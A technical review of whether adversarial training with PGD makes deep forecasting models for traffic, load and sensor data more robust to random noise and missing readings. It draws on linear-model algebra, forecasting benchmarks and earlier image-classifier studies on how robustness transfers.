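# Whether adversarial training protects deep forecasting models against random noise and missing data

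## Forecasting models, adversarial training and damaged inputs

Deep forecasting models predict the next hours or days of a measured quantity, such as road traffic, electricity load or air pollution, from its recent past. Adversarial training makes such a model more robust by training it on inputs altered by an attack algorithm. At every training step, the algorithm alters the inputs, within a small limit, to raise the model's error as much as it can. Researchers developed the method to defend against deliberate tampering, but most damage to sensor data has ordinary causes, such as noisy instruments, dropped radio links and maintenance shutdowns. It is an open question whether adversarial training also helps models cope with this ordinary damage, especially random noise and missing readings.

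The evidence so far suggests that adversarial training makes deep forecasting models somewhat more robust to random noise but hardly more robust to missing data. Lin, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Grained Temporal-Spatial Graph Learning for Stable Traffic Flow Forecasting*, trained a traffic model with and without adversarial training. The adversarially trained version did slightly better under random noise, but the two performed almost the same when readings were missing. Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting*, found that adversarial training made models less sensitive to sensor faults on the two datasets where noise and similar distortions did the most harm. On a road-traffic dataset, where gaps and frozen sensors did the most harm, average sensitivity rose slightly.

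### The forecasting task

Take a sensor in a freeway lane that records, once an hour, the share of time a vehicle was above it. A forecaster maps the last 96 of these readings (four days) to predictions of the next 96. The 96 past readings are the input window, and the 96 future steps are the horizon. Write the window as $x = (x_1, \dots, x_{96})$, the true future as $y$ and the forecast as $\hat{y} = f_\theta(x)$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. Training adjusts $\theta$ to make the mean squared error small over many historical windows:

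$$L(f_\theta(x), y) = \frac{1}{96}\sum_{h=1}^{96} (\hat{y}_h - y_h)^2$$

Sensors differ in scale, so practitioners usually standardise each reading by subtracting the sensor's mean over the training data and dividing by its standard deviation. If occupancy averages 6% with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, a reading of 10% becomes 1. In these units, a model that always predicted the average would have a mean squared error of about 1, which is a useful baseline for the error figures below.

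Sequence models differ mainly in how they process the window. A linear model computes each future value as a weighted sum of past ones. A recurrent network goes through the window hour by hour, updating a running summary. A convolutional network slides short learned filters along the window. A transformer computes from the data how much weight to give each part of the window when processing every other part.

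A graph forecaster predicts many sensors together. *Graph Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting* (Cini, Marisca and colleagues, 2023) describes the general design, in which each sensor is a node and an edge joins two sensors whose readings are related, for instance because a road segment directly connects them. The model passes messages along the edges, so that each node combines its own summary of the past with its neighbours' summaries. Readings of a jam upstream can therefore improve the forecast downstream, but a false reading upstream spreads the same way. Graph models for traffic often work at a finer time scale than the hourly sensor above; Lin and colleagues use one hour of five-minute readings to forecast up to 45 minutes ahead.

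### Adversarial perturbations and how PGD finds them

An adversarial perturbation is a change $\delta$ to the input window, chosen within a size limit to make the forecast as wrong as possible. The limit, called the budget $\varepsilon$, is the largest change allowed to any single reading. With a budget of 0.1 in standardised units, each of the lane sensor's readings could change by at most 0.4 percentage points of occupancy, which would be hard to spot on a plot. Liu, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting*, contrast this with ordinary measurement noise, which is drawn from a probability distribution and not chosen to make the forecast wrong. *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?* (2025) reports that small crafted changes can also severely degrade large pretrained forecasters, the newest class of model, and lists adversarial training among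 the defences still to explore.

The standard way to find such a change is projected gradient descent, or PGD. For the lane sensor it runs as follows.

1. Start from the true window, or from a random point within the budget around it.
2. Run the forecaster and compute its error.
3. Holding the weights fixed, compute the gradient of the error with respect to each of the 96 readings. A positive value means that raising this reading slightly would raise the error.
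4. Move every reading by a fixed step $\alpha$ in whichever direction raises the error.
5. Pull any reading that has strayed further than $\varepsilon$ from its true value back to the edge of the allowed range.
6. Repeat from step 2.

In one line, with $x^{(k)}$ for the window after $k$ rounds:

$$x^{(k+1)} = \mathrm{clip}_{[x-\varepsilon,\;x+\varepsilon]}\Big(x^{(k)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x^{(k)}), y)\big)\Big)$$

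Suppose a reading's original value is 0.50, the budget is 0.10 and the step size is 0.04. If the gradient at that reading stays positive, the reading moves to 0.54, then 0.58, then 0.62, which clipping reduces to 0.60. By the next step, the other 95 readings have also moved and the gradient at this reading may have turned negative, in which case the reading drops to 0.56. The older fast gradient sign method takes a single step with $\alpha = \varepsilon$, which takes less computation but usually produces a weaker attack.

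In forecasting, unlike in image recognition, the $y$ in the formula is a future value. *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Spatiotemporal Traffic Forecasting Models* (Liu, Liu and Jiang, 2022) points out that someone attacking a live traffic system cannot know this value. The paper's attack instead uses a substitute derived from the forecasting model, with small random offsets. Training does not have this problem, because historical data already include the values to be forecast.

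Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the now standard formulation, for image classifiers. Written for a forecaster, it is

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

where $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest absolute change to any reading and the expectation averages over windows. The inner maximum is the attack, which PGD solves approximately. The outer minimum is training: take the perturbed windows PGD has produced, keep the true futures as targets, and update the weights to reduce the error. Ten PGD steps mean roughly ten extra passes through the network for each update, so the method is expensive.

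If training makes the inner maximum small, no perturbation within the budget can cause a large error. However, PGD finds only a local maximum, so a worse perturbation might exist elsewhere in the allowed range. Mądry and colleagues checked for this by restarting PGD 100,000 times on individual images. The errors it reached clustered tightly, without extreme outliers, which suggests that PGD rarely misses a much worse perturbation. This evidence comes from image classifiers, though, and a forecaster's error surface may look different.

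### Noise, scattered gaps and long gaps

Gaussian noise adds an independent random amount to every reading:

$$x'_t = x_t + \sigma z_t, \qquad z_t \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1)$$

The noise level $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the added noise. About a third of the added values exceed $\sigma$ in size, and about one in twenty exceeds $2\sigma$. *From Observations to States* (2026) uses typical levels, setting $\sigma$ to 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 on ETTh1, a dataset of hourly readings from an electricity transformer.

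Noise levels can be compared only if they are in the same units. Lin and colleagues also use levels from 0.1 to 0.5, but they describe subtracting the mean from their traffic data and do not mention dividing by the standard deviation. If they did not divide, their strongest noise typically shifts a traffic count by about half a vehicle, while the model's ordinary error 15 minutes ahead is about seven to nine vehicles. That would be a very gentle test, so a slight benefit on it would be only weak evidence that adversarial training protects against noise.

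Missing data, unlike noise, requires a fill rule to set what replaces the missing readings, because the forecaster still needs 96 numbers as input. The simplest rule is to fill with zero, which represents the sensor's average in standardised units and an empty road in raw units. Other rules, such as repeating the last reading, damage the window differently. Some models also accept a mask, a parallel table of ones and zeros marking which readings are real. Without a mask, a forecaster has no direct way to distinguish a filled-in zero from a measured one.

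The pattern of missing readings matters as much as their number. In the scattered case, each reading drops out independently with a fixed probability. At 30%, about 29 of the 96 hours are missing, but roughly nine in ten of those have a recorded reading right before or after them, which is a decent substitute on a smooth daily curve. If 29 consecutive hours are missing instead, a whole daily cycle is lost, including both rush hours, and 27 of the 29 hours have no recorded reading on either side. Real outages often follow this second pattern. Cini and colleagues note that readout and communication failures leave entire blocks of observations empty, sometimes permanently.

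The two direct tests remove data in different ways, so a method could pass one and fail the other. Lin and colleagues set a random 10, 30 or 50% of readings to zero. Windmann and colleagues remove one continuous stretch of up to 48 hours from the 96-hour window, at the same time for every sensor.

### What would count as transfer

Transfer means improvement against a kind of damage that training did not use. To test for it, an experimenter trains the same architecture on the same data twice, once normally and once adversarially, then damages the test inputs of both in the same way and compares their forecasts with the undamaged future values. The architecture must stay the same because it also affects how well a model handles damage. When Lin and colleagues removed readings, their model, TSFusion, stayed well ahead of rival models, but that lead came from its architecture. Transfer would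 appear as a difference between the normally and adversarially trained versions of TSFusion, and their results were nearly the same.

Whether adversarial training also protects a forecasting model against random noise and missing data has to be measured, because the min-max objective doesn't guarantee it. The objective limits the model's error only for changes within the perturbation budget $\varepsilon$, which both Gaussian noise and missing data can exceed. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, Gaussian noise pushes about a third of the readings outside the allowed range when $\sigma = 0.1$, and about 84% when $\sigma = 0.5$. Filling in a rush-hour reading of 2 with zero changes it by twenty times the budget. Even when noise stays within the budget, an ordinary model's error may already be below the limit that adversarial training sets, because random changes seldom line up in the harmful direction.

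There are three quantities to measure. Clean error is the forecast error on undamaged inputs. Error on damaged inputs is the same average after the damage. Degradation is the second divided by the first:

$$\text{degradation} = \frac{\text{error on damaged inputs}}{\text{clean error}}$$

A value of 1 means the damage did not worsen the forecasts. A method can appear to help by one of these measures but not by another, as happened in one of the training runs that Windmann and colleagues report. That run trained TSMixer, a forecasting model built from simple fully connected layers, on hourly occupancy data from 862 freeway sensors. The damaged-input figures for each version are for the fault that worsened its forecasts most.

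| | Ordinary training | PGD adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Clean error | 0.631 | 0.570 |
| Error on damaged inputs | 0.814 | 0.783 |
| Degradation | 1.290 | 1.373 |

Adversarial training lowered the model's error on both clean and damaged inputs, but degradation, the ratio of damaged to clean error, still rose. Part of the rise comes from the smaller clean error, which would have pushed the ratio up to 1.321 even if damage had still added 0.183 to the error. The rest is a real loss of robustness, because damage now adds 0.213. Degradation also rose in the benchmark's two other training runs of the same model, while error on damaged inputs fell slightly in one and rose in the other.

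On this run, the adversarially trained model is the better choice of the two to install, since its forecasts are better with or without the fault. However, adversarial training did not protect against the fault here. The adversarially trained model lost a larger share of its accuracy to the fault than the other model did, and it stayed ahead on damaged inputs only because it was a better forecaster to begin with.

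Degradation is also misleading when read alone. On the same freeway data, a rule that repeats the previous day has a degradation of 1.210, against 1.676 for the transformer PatchTST. The rule degrades less because it is already inaccurate on clean data, with an error of 1.270. PatchTST's clean error is 0.453, and it rises only to 0.759 under the fault that harms it most.

Many robustness experiments report only error on damaged inputs. *From Observations to States*, which proposes training forecasters in a learned internal representation, reports that its method cuts PatchTST's error from 0.5044 to 0.4761 when 30% of readings are missing. It also reports lower error at every damage level tested, including zero. An improvement that also appears on clean data may reflect better general accuracy rather than robustness, so a claim that adversarial training protects against noise or missing data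 should be accompanied by the error on clean inputs and the increase in error caused by damage.

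## What each kind of damage does to a linear forecaster

For a linear forecaster, a few lines of algebra give the exact error caused by an attack, by random noise and by gaps filled with zeros. The results show what adversarial training changes in a model, and whether that change also helps against random noise and missing data. The linear case also matters in practice because linear forecasters are in serious use. *An Analysis of Linear Time Series Forecasting Models* (2024) proves that several popular ones are essentially ordinary least-squares regression, and *OLinear* (2025) reports that its linear-based model outperforms leading transformers.

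### The three error formulas

A linear forecaster predicts a future value $y$ as $w\cdot x = w_1x_1+\dots+w_dx_d$, with one weight per past reading. Its clean residual, $r = y - w\cdot x$, is the true value minus the forecast on undamaged inputs. If damage changes the input by $\delta$, the forecast changes by $w\cdot\delta$ and the squared error becomes $(r - w\cdot\delta)^2$.

An attacker with budget $\varepsilon$ can move the forecast by up to $\varepsilon|w_i|$ through reading $i$. By choosing the direction of each change, the attacker makes all these movements push the forecast further from $y$. They add up to $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights, so the worst squared error is

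$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}(r - w\cdot\delta)^2 = \big(|r| + \varepsilon\|w\|_1\big)^2$$

*Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) uses a version of this formula that also covers other limits on the attack. The formula gives the inner maximum directly, so PGD is unnecessary for a linear model.

Gaussian noise moves the forecast by $\sigma\, w\cdot z$. This movement is zero on average, because it is as likely to be upward as downward, and its variance is $\sigma^2$ times the sum of the squared weights, $\|w\|_2^2$. The expected squared error is therefore

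$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r-\sigma\,w\cdot z)^2\big] = r^2 + \sigma^2\|w\|_2^2$$

For missing data, suppose that each reading drops out independently with probability $p$ and that zero takes its place. On average the weighted sum loses a share $p$ of its value, so the average residual is $y-(1-p)\,w\cdot x = r + p\,w\cdot x$. The residual also varies around that average, depending on which readings drop out, and reading $i$ contributes $p(1-p)w_i^2x_i^2$ to the variance. The expected squared error is the square of the average plus the variance:

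$$\big(r + p\,w\cdot x\big)^2 + p(1-p)\sum_i w_i^2x_i^2$$

Ayme, Boyer and colleagues (2023), in *Naive imputation implicitly regularizes high-dimensional linear models*, derive the same expression averaged over a whole dataset.

Apart from their effect on $r$, the readings appear only in the zero-filling formula. Replacing a reading with zero adds almost no error if it was already near zero, but can add a lot if it was a rush-hour peak. Noise of a given strength adds the same expected error to every window.

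With a horizon of 96 steps, each step has its own weights. The noise and zero-filling formulas still hold when averaged over the steps, but the attack formula becomes an upper limit because the attacker must use the same perturbation for all 96 steps.

### Equal under attack, unequal under noise

Suppose a window holds four readings, $x=(1,1,1,1)$, and the true next value is $y=1$. Forecaster A repeats the last reading, so its weights are $(0,0,0,1)$. Forecaster B averages all four, with weights of ¼ each. Both forecast 1, so both have a residual of zero on the clean window.

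The absolute weights of A and B both sum to 1, so with a budget of 0.1 the two models have the same worst-case error, $0.1^2 = 0.01$. Under noise with $\sigma=0.5$, A's expected error is 0.25 because its squared weights sum to 1, while B's is 0.0625 because its squared weights sum to ¼. Measuring only adversarial robustness would miss this fourfold difference.

Zero filling also favours B. With $p=0.25$, the last reading is missing a quarter of the time. A then forecasts 0 and has a squared error of 1, so its expected error is 0.25. B's expected error is $0.0625 + 0.1875\times 0.25\approx 0.109$, because it rarely loses more than one or two of its four readings.

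B's advantage depends on the damage affecting each reading independently. If a miscalibrated sensor adds the same random offset to all four readings, the offsets don't cancel in the average, and B's error at $\sigma=0.5$ is 0.25, the same as A's. If all four readings go missing together a quarter of the time, both models also have an error of 0.25. The general formula of Ayme and colleagues covers this case through the covariance between one reading's absence and another's. The long outages in the benchmark by Windmann and colleagues resemble this case more than they resemble scattered gaps.

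### An attacker who deletes readings

Training against small changes to every reading treats A and B alike, but training against an attacker who deletes readings would strongly favour B. In *Nightmare at Test Time*, Globerson and Roweis (2006) trained classifiers against an attacker who sets up to $K$ inputs of each example to zero, choosing those whose removal does the most harm. They did this so that a model would not rely too heavily on any single input, which might later fail or disappear. If such an attacker deletes one reading from the example window, A's error is 1 and B's is $0.25^2=0.0625$.

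Globerson and Roweis tested the method on pairs of easily confused handwritten digits, with 50 training images per digit. They deleted up to 150 of the 784 pixels at random from the test images. Their classifier lost less accuracy than a support vector machine, a standard linear classifier, so training against worst-case deletions protected against random ones. The best $K$ was usually well below the number of pixels deleted in the test, as expected when the training attacker chooses the most harmful pixels and the test deletes pixels at random. The conditions were favourable, however, because Globerson and Roweis tuned both methods on held-out images with the same amount of deletion as the test.

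### Why smaller weights help against noise but not zero filling

By the noise formula, smaller weights reduce the error that noise adds. Reducing A's single weight from 1 to 0.8 lowers its forecast on clean inputs to 0.8, which leaves a residual of 0.2. Under noise, the expected error is $0.04 + 0.25\times0.64 = 0.20$, down from 0.25. The best weight for A at this noise level is 0.8, because any further reduction adds more clean error than it removes in noise error.

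The same change makes zero filling worse. When the last reading is missing, A still forecasts 0 and has an error of 1. In the other three quarters of cases, A's error rises from 0 to 0.04. The expected error therefore rises from 0.25 to 0.28.

Noise pushes the forecast up as often as down, so a smaller weight reduces its effect. But zero filling always pulls A's forecast towards zero, and so does shrinking the weight. In the formula, the residual of 0.2 and the average loss from zero filling, $0.25\times0.8=0.2$, have the same sign, so they add to 0.4 before squaring. A forecaster that overshot on clean inputs would have a negative residual, and zero filling would partly correct the overshoot.

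The best weights for zero filling are therefore larger than those for clean data, and evenly spread. Raising each of B's weights from 0.25 to about 0.31 cuts its zero-filling error from 0.109 to 0.077 but more than doubles its noise error, from 0.0625 to 0.148. Ayme and colleagues give a similar example with $d$ identical inputs, half of them missing on average. Putting a weight of 1 on a single input gives an expected error of ½. Giving every input a weight of $2/d$ reduces the error to $1/d$, because the doubled weights make up for the missing half.

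This works because the inputs contain overlapping information, as neighbouring hours of sensor data often do. Ayme and colleagues show that the loss of accuracy shrinks as this redundancy grows. Suppose that six equally strong patterns accounted for all the variation in 96 standardised readings. Their bound implies that if 30% of the readings went missing at random, the model would lose at most about 2.7% of the variance that the best linear forecast explains on complete data. However, the model gets this benefit only if its weights are chosen for zero-filled inputs.

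### Training noise, dropout and weight penalties

Under randomised training, a linear model's training error, averaged over the noise, is its ordinary error plus $\sigma^2\|w\|_2^2$. Minimising this error is exactly ridge regression, which adds a penalty on squared weights. *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization* (Wager, Wang and Liang, 2013) sets out this equivalence and a closely related one for dropout.

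Dropout, in the form they study, sets each input to zero with probability $p$ during training and divides the surviving inputs by $1-p$. The division keeps the weighted sum correct on average, which removes the pull towards zero. For a linear forecaster the expected error becomes

$$r^2 + \frac{p}{1-p}\sum_i w_i^2x_i^2$$

In standardised units every input has an average square of 1, so over a whole dataset, training with dropout is also equivalent to ridge regression. Dropping 20% of the readings gives a penalty factor of $0.2/0.8 = 0.25$, the same as noise with $\sigma = 0.5$. A linear forecaster trained either way would learn the same weights.

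Those weights are too small for plain zero filling, which doesn't rescale the surviving readings. Ridge regression with a matching penalty gets their proportions right, but each weight has to be multiplied by $1/(1-p)$, which makes it about 43% larger when 30% of readings are missing. Protection against noise and protection against zero filling both favour spreading weight over many readings, but they call for different overall weight sizes.

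### When adversarial training shrinks the weights

Adversarial training penalises the sum of absolute weights, and it does so in an unusual way. Expanding the attack formula gives

$$\big(|r|+\varepsilon\|w\|_1\big)^2 = r^2 + 2\varepsilon|r|\,\|w\|_1 + \varepsilon^2\|w\|_1^2$$

The middle term penalizes weights on windows the model already forecasts badly, and it also penalizes moving away from an exact fit. Under noise, shrinking the weights slightly from an exact fit barely matters, because a residual of 0.01 adds only 0.0001 to the squared error. Under attack, the same residual adds to the error the attacker causes before squaring. When A's weight falls from 1 to 0.8, its worst-case squared error at $\varepsilon=0.1$ rises from 0.01 to 0.078. On this single window, adversarial training leaves A's weight at 1 for every budget below 1 and sets it to 0 for every budget above 1.

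Ribeiro and colleagues prove that this behaviour is general. If a linear model has more weights than training examples and can fit them all exactly, adversarial training with a budget below a certain threshold selects the exact fit with the smallest $\|w\|_1$, and lowering the budget further does not change the solution. In their synthetic experiments with 60 examples and 200 inputs, the training error of adversarial training fell abruptly to zero at the predicted threshold, while that of ridge regression approached zero gradually.

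Selecting the smallest exact fit can still be a large improvement. Consider a forecaster C that continues the straight line through the last two readings, with weights $(0,0,-1,2)$. It also forecasts 1 on the example window, but its absolute weights sum to 3 and its squared weights to 5. Adversarial training on that window would reject C in favour of a forecaster such as A or B, and C is by far the worst of them under all three kinds of damage:

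| Forecaster | Clean error | Attack, ε = 0.1 | Noise, σ = 0.5 | Zero filling, p = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: last reading | 0 | 0.010 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| A with weight 0.8 | 0.040 | 0.078 | 0.200 | 0.280 |
| B: average of four | 0 | 0.010 | 0.063 | 0.109 |
| B with weights of 0.31 | 0.053 | 0.125 | 0.148 | 0.077 |
| C: line through last two | 0 | 0.090 | 1.250 | 1.000 |

Adversarial training can protect against both noise and missing data when an ordinary model relies on large weights of opposite sign. But the training removes these weights only if they add little accuracy. When readings of 1, 2, 3 and 4 are followed by 5, C is exactly right and A is off by 1, so C also has the lower worst-case error at this budget.

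When there are more training examples than weights, an exact fit is usually impossible, and adversarial training shrinks the weights. Linear forecasters are normally in this situation, since one year of hourly readings supplies about 8,500 overlapping windows for 96 weights. Ribeiro and colleagues show that, for inputs distributed symmetrically around zero, adversarial training is close to Lasso, a regression method that penalises $\|w\|_1$ and sets many weights to exactly zero. On data from 442 diabetes patients, the two methods gave almost indistinguishable weights.

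Lasso-like shrinkage lowers $\|w\|_1$, which also caps the noise damage, since $\|w\|_2$ never exceeds $\|w\|_1$. But it does not spread the weights, and among similar inputs it tends to keep the most informative one, which in forecasting is often the latest reading. Adversarial training could therefore push a linear model towards a shrunken version of A. That model would be better than A under noise, worse than A under zero filling, and worse than B under both.

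At a large enough budget, every weight becomes zero and the model always predicts the average. Ribeiro and colleagues give the exact threshold. If the target is standardised and normally distributed, and its best single predictor has a correlation of 0.9 with it, the threshold is about 1.13, far above a budget of 0.1.

A deep forecaster often has more weights than training windows, so it might be closer to the regime where small budgets cause no shrinkage. This is a guess, because the theorem covers only linear models.

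### Why random noise is weaker than an attack

Suppose a forecaster gives each of 96 readings a weight of 1/96. An attack that shifts every reading by 0.1 in the same direction moves the forecast by 0.1. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 typically moves it by only $0.1/\sqrt{96}\approx0.01$, about 9.8 times less, because the random changes mostly cancel.

The gap in squared error is larger still. If the clean residual is 0.5, the attack raises the squared error from 0.25 to 0.36, an increase of 0.11. The noise raises it by about 0.0001, roughly a thousandth as much. Most of the difference arises because the attacker can always push the forecast in the direction of the existing error.

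For other weights, the ratio of the two movements is $\|w\|_1/\|w\|_2$. This is 1 for A, which has nothing to average, and 2 for B. Equal weights give the largest possible ratio, $\sqrt d$ for $d$ readings. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) had already proved that a linear classifier tolerates random noise about $\sqrt d$ times larger than the smallest successful attack. The paper measures perturbations by their Euclidean length, so this factor applies however the weights are distributed.

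An ordinary forecaster that averages many readings may gain little from adversarial training when noise is mild. If it weights 96 readings equally, noise needs a standard deviation of about 1, as large as the natural variation in the data, to typically move the forecast as far as an attack with a budget of 0.1.

### From weights to input gradients

Close to any given window, a deep forecaster behaves roughly like a linear model, but its weights change from window to window. The gradient of the forecast, $\nabla f(x)$, takes the place of $w$ and gives how fast the forecast changes with each reading. A small attack moves the forecast by about $\varepsilon\|\nabla f(x)\|_1$, and small noise typically moves it by about $\sigma\|\nabla f(x)\|_2$.

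Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) show in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* that training on small attacks is approximately the same as penalising the gradient of the error. For a forecaster trained on squared error, their penalty corresponds to the middle term of the expanded attack formula, with $\nabla f(x)$ in place of $w$. In their experiments on image classifiers, average gradient size closely tracked vulnerability to attack. Gradients also differed markedly between training and test data, so a model may be less stable on new windows than on those it learned from.

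Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, showed that adding a little random noise to a neural network's inputs during training amounts to penalising the squared gradient of its output. The algebra also produces a term containing second derivatives, but Bishop proved that this term vanishes at the best solution, to the same order of approximation. For a model with many outputs, *Unrolled gradients in disguise* (2026) derives a similar penalty on the Jacobian, the table of derivatives of every output with respect to every input.

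The location of the gradient's large entries therefore matters as much as its overall size. *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?* found that the 25 most sensitive readings in each input window cluster near the end. In this respect large pretrained forecasters look more like A than B, so the harm from noise would be closer to that from an attack than the factor of $\sqrt d$ suggests. In the same experiments, longer windows improved accuracy on clean data but amplified attacks. When the attacker could change half the readings, extending the window from 128 to 512 readings raised the error more than sevenfold.

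The linear approximation gets worse as the change to the input grows. *Layer-Specific Lipschitz Modulation for Fault-Tolerant Multimodal Representation Learning* (2026) bounds the approximation's error by a constant times $\|\delta\|_2^2$, the sum of the squared changes. For 96 readings, this sum is at most 0.96 for an attack with a budget of 0.1, about 24 for noise with $\sigma=0.5$, and about 29 when 30% of standardised readings are replaced with zero. A small gradient at the true window is therefore a much weaker guide to the effect of noise or missing readings than to the effect of the attack used in training.

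*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) extends the $\sqrt d$ result to nonlinear classifiers, but only if the boundary between classes is nearly flat, and it must be flatter the more inputs there are. Adversarial training seems to make models flatter. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) measured departures from local linearity on 10,000 photographs and found them about a hundred times smaller in adversarially trained image classifiers than in ordinary ones. The gradient may therefore be a better guide to an adversarially trained forecaster than to an ordinary one, though nobody appears to have made the same measurement on forecasters.

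For nonlinear models, finding the exact worst-case change to the inputs is generally intractable, as Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues (2025) note in *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features*. They recover a formula like the linear one for kernel methods, a family of nonlinear models, by letting the attacker alter the model's internal features instead.

A fragile model can also have small or uninformative gradients. In *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, TimeMoE, a pretrained forecaster that routes each input through a few of many subnetworks, seemed fairly resistant to PGD, but a random search that used only the model's forecasts did more damage on all eight datasets. On daily counts of US births, PGD raised the error by 81% on average and the random search by 160%. The paper suggests that the routing disrupts the gradients that PGD relies on. If so, adversarial training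 with PGD would train such a model on weaker attacks than it could face, and low error under PGD would be poor evidence of robustness to anything else.

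## What image classification found about transfer

The expectation that adversarial training also helps against random noise comes from research on image classifiers. Studies from 2019 to 2021 found large gains against noise and some kinds of blur, but losses against fog and reduced contrast. Work from 2025 and 2026 has mostly confirmed the link with noise and complicated the usual explanation for the losses.

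### Why errors under noise imply nearby attacks

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, connected a classifier's error rate under Gaussian noise to the size of the smallest successful attack. Take an image that the model classifies correctly, and suppose that the boundary beyond which the model gets it wrong is flat. Let $d$ be the straight-line distance from the image to that boundary. Noise moves the image in a random direction, but only the movement straight towards the boundary matters. This movement is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, however many pixels the image has. The model therefore misclassifies a share $\mu = \Phi(-d/\sigma)$ of noisy copies, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Solving for the distance gives

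$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and a model misclassifies 1% of noisy copies of an image at $\sigma=0.1$, the nearest error is at a distance of 0.23 from the image. Each photograph in CIFAR-10, a standard dataset with ten categories, consists of 3,072 numbers, so a typical noisy copy is 5.54 away, about 24 times as far. A model can therefore classify 99% of the noisy copies correctly and still fail on a much smaller change chosen to cause an error.

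The same formula predicts that robustness from adversarial training transfers to random noise. If the training moved the boundary from a distance of 0.1 to 0.2, the error rate at $\sigma=0.1$ would fall from 16% to 2.3%.

The argument depends on the assumptions that noise leaves the correct answer unchanged, that it is independent and equally strong in every pixel, and that the boundary is flat. Ford and colleagues checked the last assumption by comparing, for each image, the noise level that produced a 1% error rate with the distance to the nearest error PGD could find. Most images from CIFAR-10 and the larger ImageNet collection fell close to the line given by the formula. Adversarial training increased both the noise level and the distance on average.

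They also prove a theorem that does not assume a flat boundary. For any classifier with a noise error rate $\mu$ below one half, the median distance from a *noisy* image to the nearest error is at most $-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$. A model that resists attacks on noisy images must therefore make few errors under noise. But adversarial training protects against attacks on clean images, so the theorem does not guarantee that the robustness transfers to noise.

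In one of their own experiments, transfer failed. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, an adversarially trained model was 78.2% accurate under noise with $\sigma=0.3$, while an ordinary model was 96.9% accurate. Under pepper noise, the accuracies were 27.5% and 81.4%. Pepper noise normally turns random pixels black, which would make it the closest image counterpart to filling scattered gaps with zero. The adversarially trained model probably did worse because it had learned to round each pixel to black or white. Rounding cancels every small change, but if the cut-off is halfway, noise with $\sigma=0.3$ pushes about one pixel in twenty across it.

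More recent evidence supports the link between adversarial training and robustness to mild random noise. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 training methods, including some designed for random perturbations, across 229 image models. In most cases adversarial training did better than those specialized methods against both attacks and random perturbations, though it lowered accuracy on clean images and widened the gap between training and test performance. But the random perturbations stayed within a small distance of the original image, so the results are weaker evidence about the heavy noise common in forecasting tests.

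Protection can also transfer from random noise to attacks. *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (2026) injected random noise into a network's internal activations, with correlations copied from the network's responses to altered images. Noise modelled on responses to Gaussian noise protected against attacks about as well as noise modelled on responses to attacks. Protection against other image changes mostly did not transfer. Noise modelled on responses to brightness changes or snow helped against brightness changes, but the other kinds of noise did little or nothing.

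### Better against noise and blur, worse against fog

*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) compared ordinary and adversarially trained classifiers on CIFAR-10-C, a benchmark that applies 15 types of corruption to CIFAR-10 test images at five severities. The table gives some of the classifiers' accuracies in per cent, along with each one's drop from its own accuracy on clean images, calculated before rounding.

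| Images | Ordinary | Adversarial | Ordinary: drop | Adversarial: drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3 | 87.3 | – | – |
| Shot noise | 67.7 | 82.8 | 28.5 | 4.5 |
| Impulse noise | 54.3 | 68.8 | 42.0 | 18.4 |
| Glass blur | 56.8 | 80.2 | 39.5 | 7.1 |
| Motion blur | 80.8 | 80.5 | 15.5 | 6.8 |
| Brightness | 94.9 | 87.1 | 1.3 | 0.2 |
| Contrast | 82.3 | 77.0 | 14.0 | 10.3 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 72.6 | 6.3 | 14.6 |
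| Average of all 15 | 77.3 | 81.0 | 19.0 | 6.3 |

With adversarial training, accuracy rose on eight corruptions and fell on seven. Most of the falls reflect the adversarially trained model's accuracy on clean images, which was nine percentage points lower than the ordinary model's. Fog was the only corruption that lowered the adversarially trained model's accuracy from its clean level by more than it lowered the ordinary model's.

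The result for contrast depends on which ordinary model is used for comparison. Ford and colleagues tested one that was 92.2% accurate on low-contrast images, ten points better than the one in the table. Compared with that model, the adversarially trained model was less robust to contrast changes, and at the highest severity its accuracy was 55.3% rather than 85.7%.

### How the budget changes the result

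*A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) reported much less favourable results on ImageNet-C, the corrupted version of ImageNet. Adversarial training could strongly reduce robustness, especially to fog and contrast changes. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, attribute much of the disagreement to the perturbation budget. Earlier studies had used published models trained to resist fairly strong attacks, without checking whether a smaller budget would work better against corruptions.

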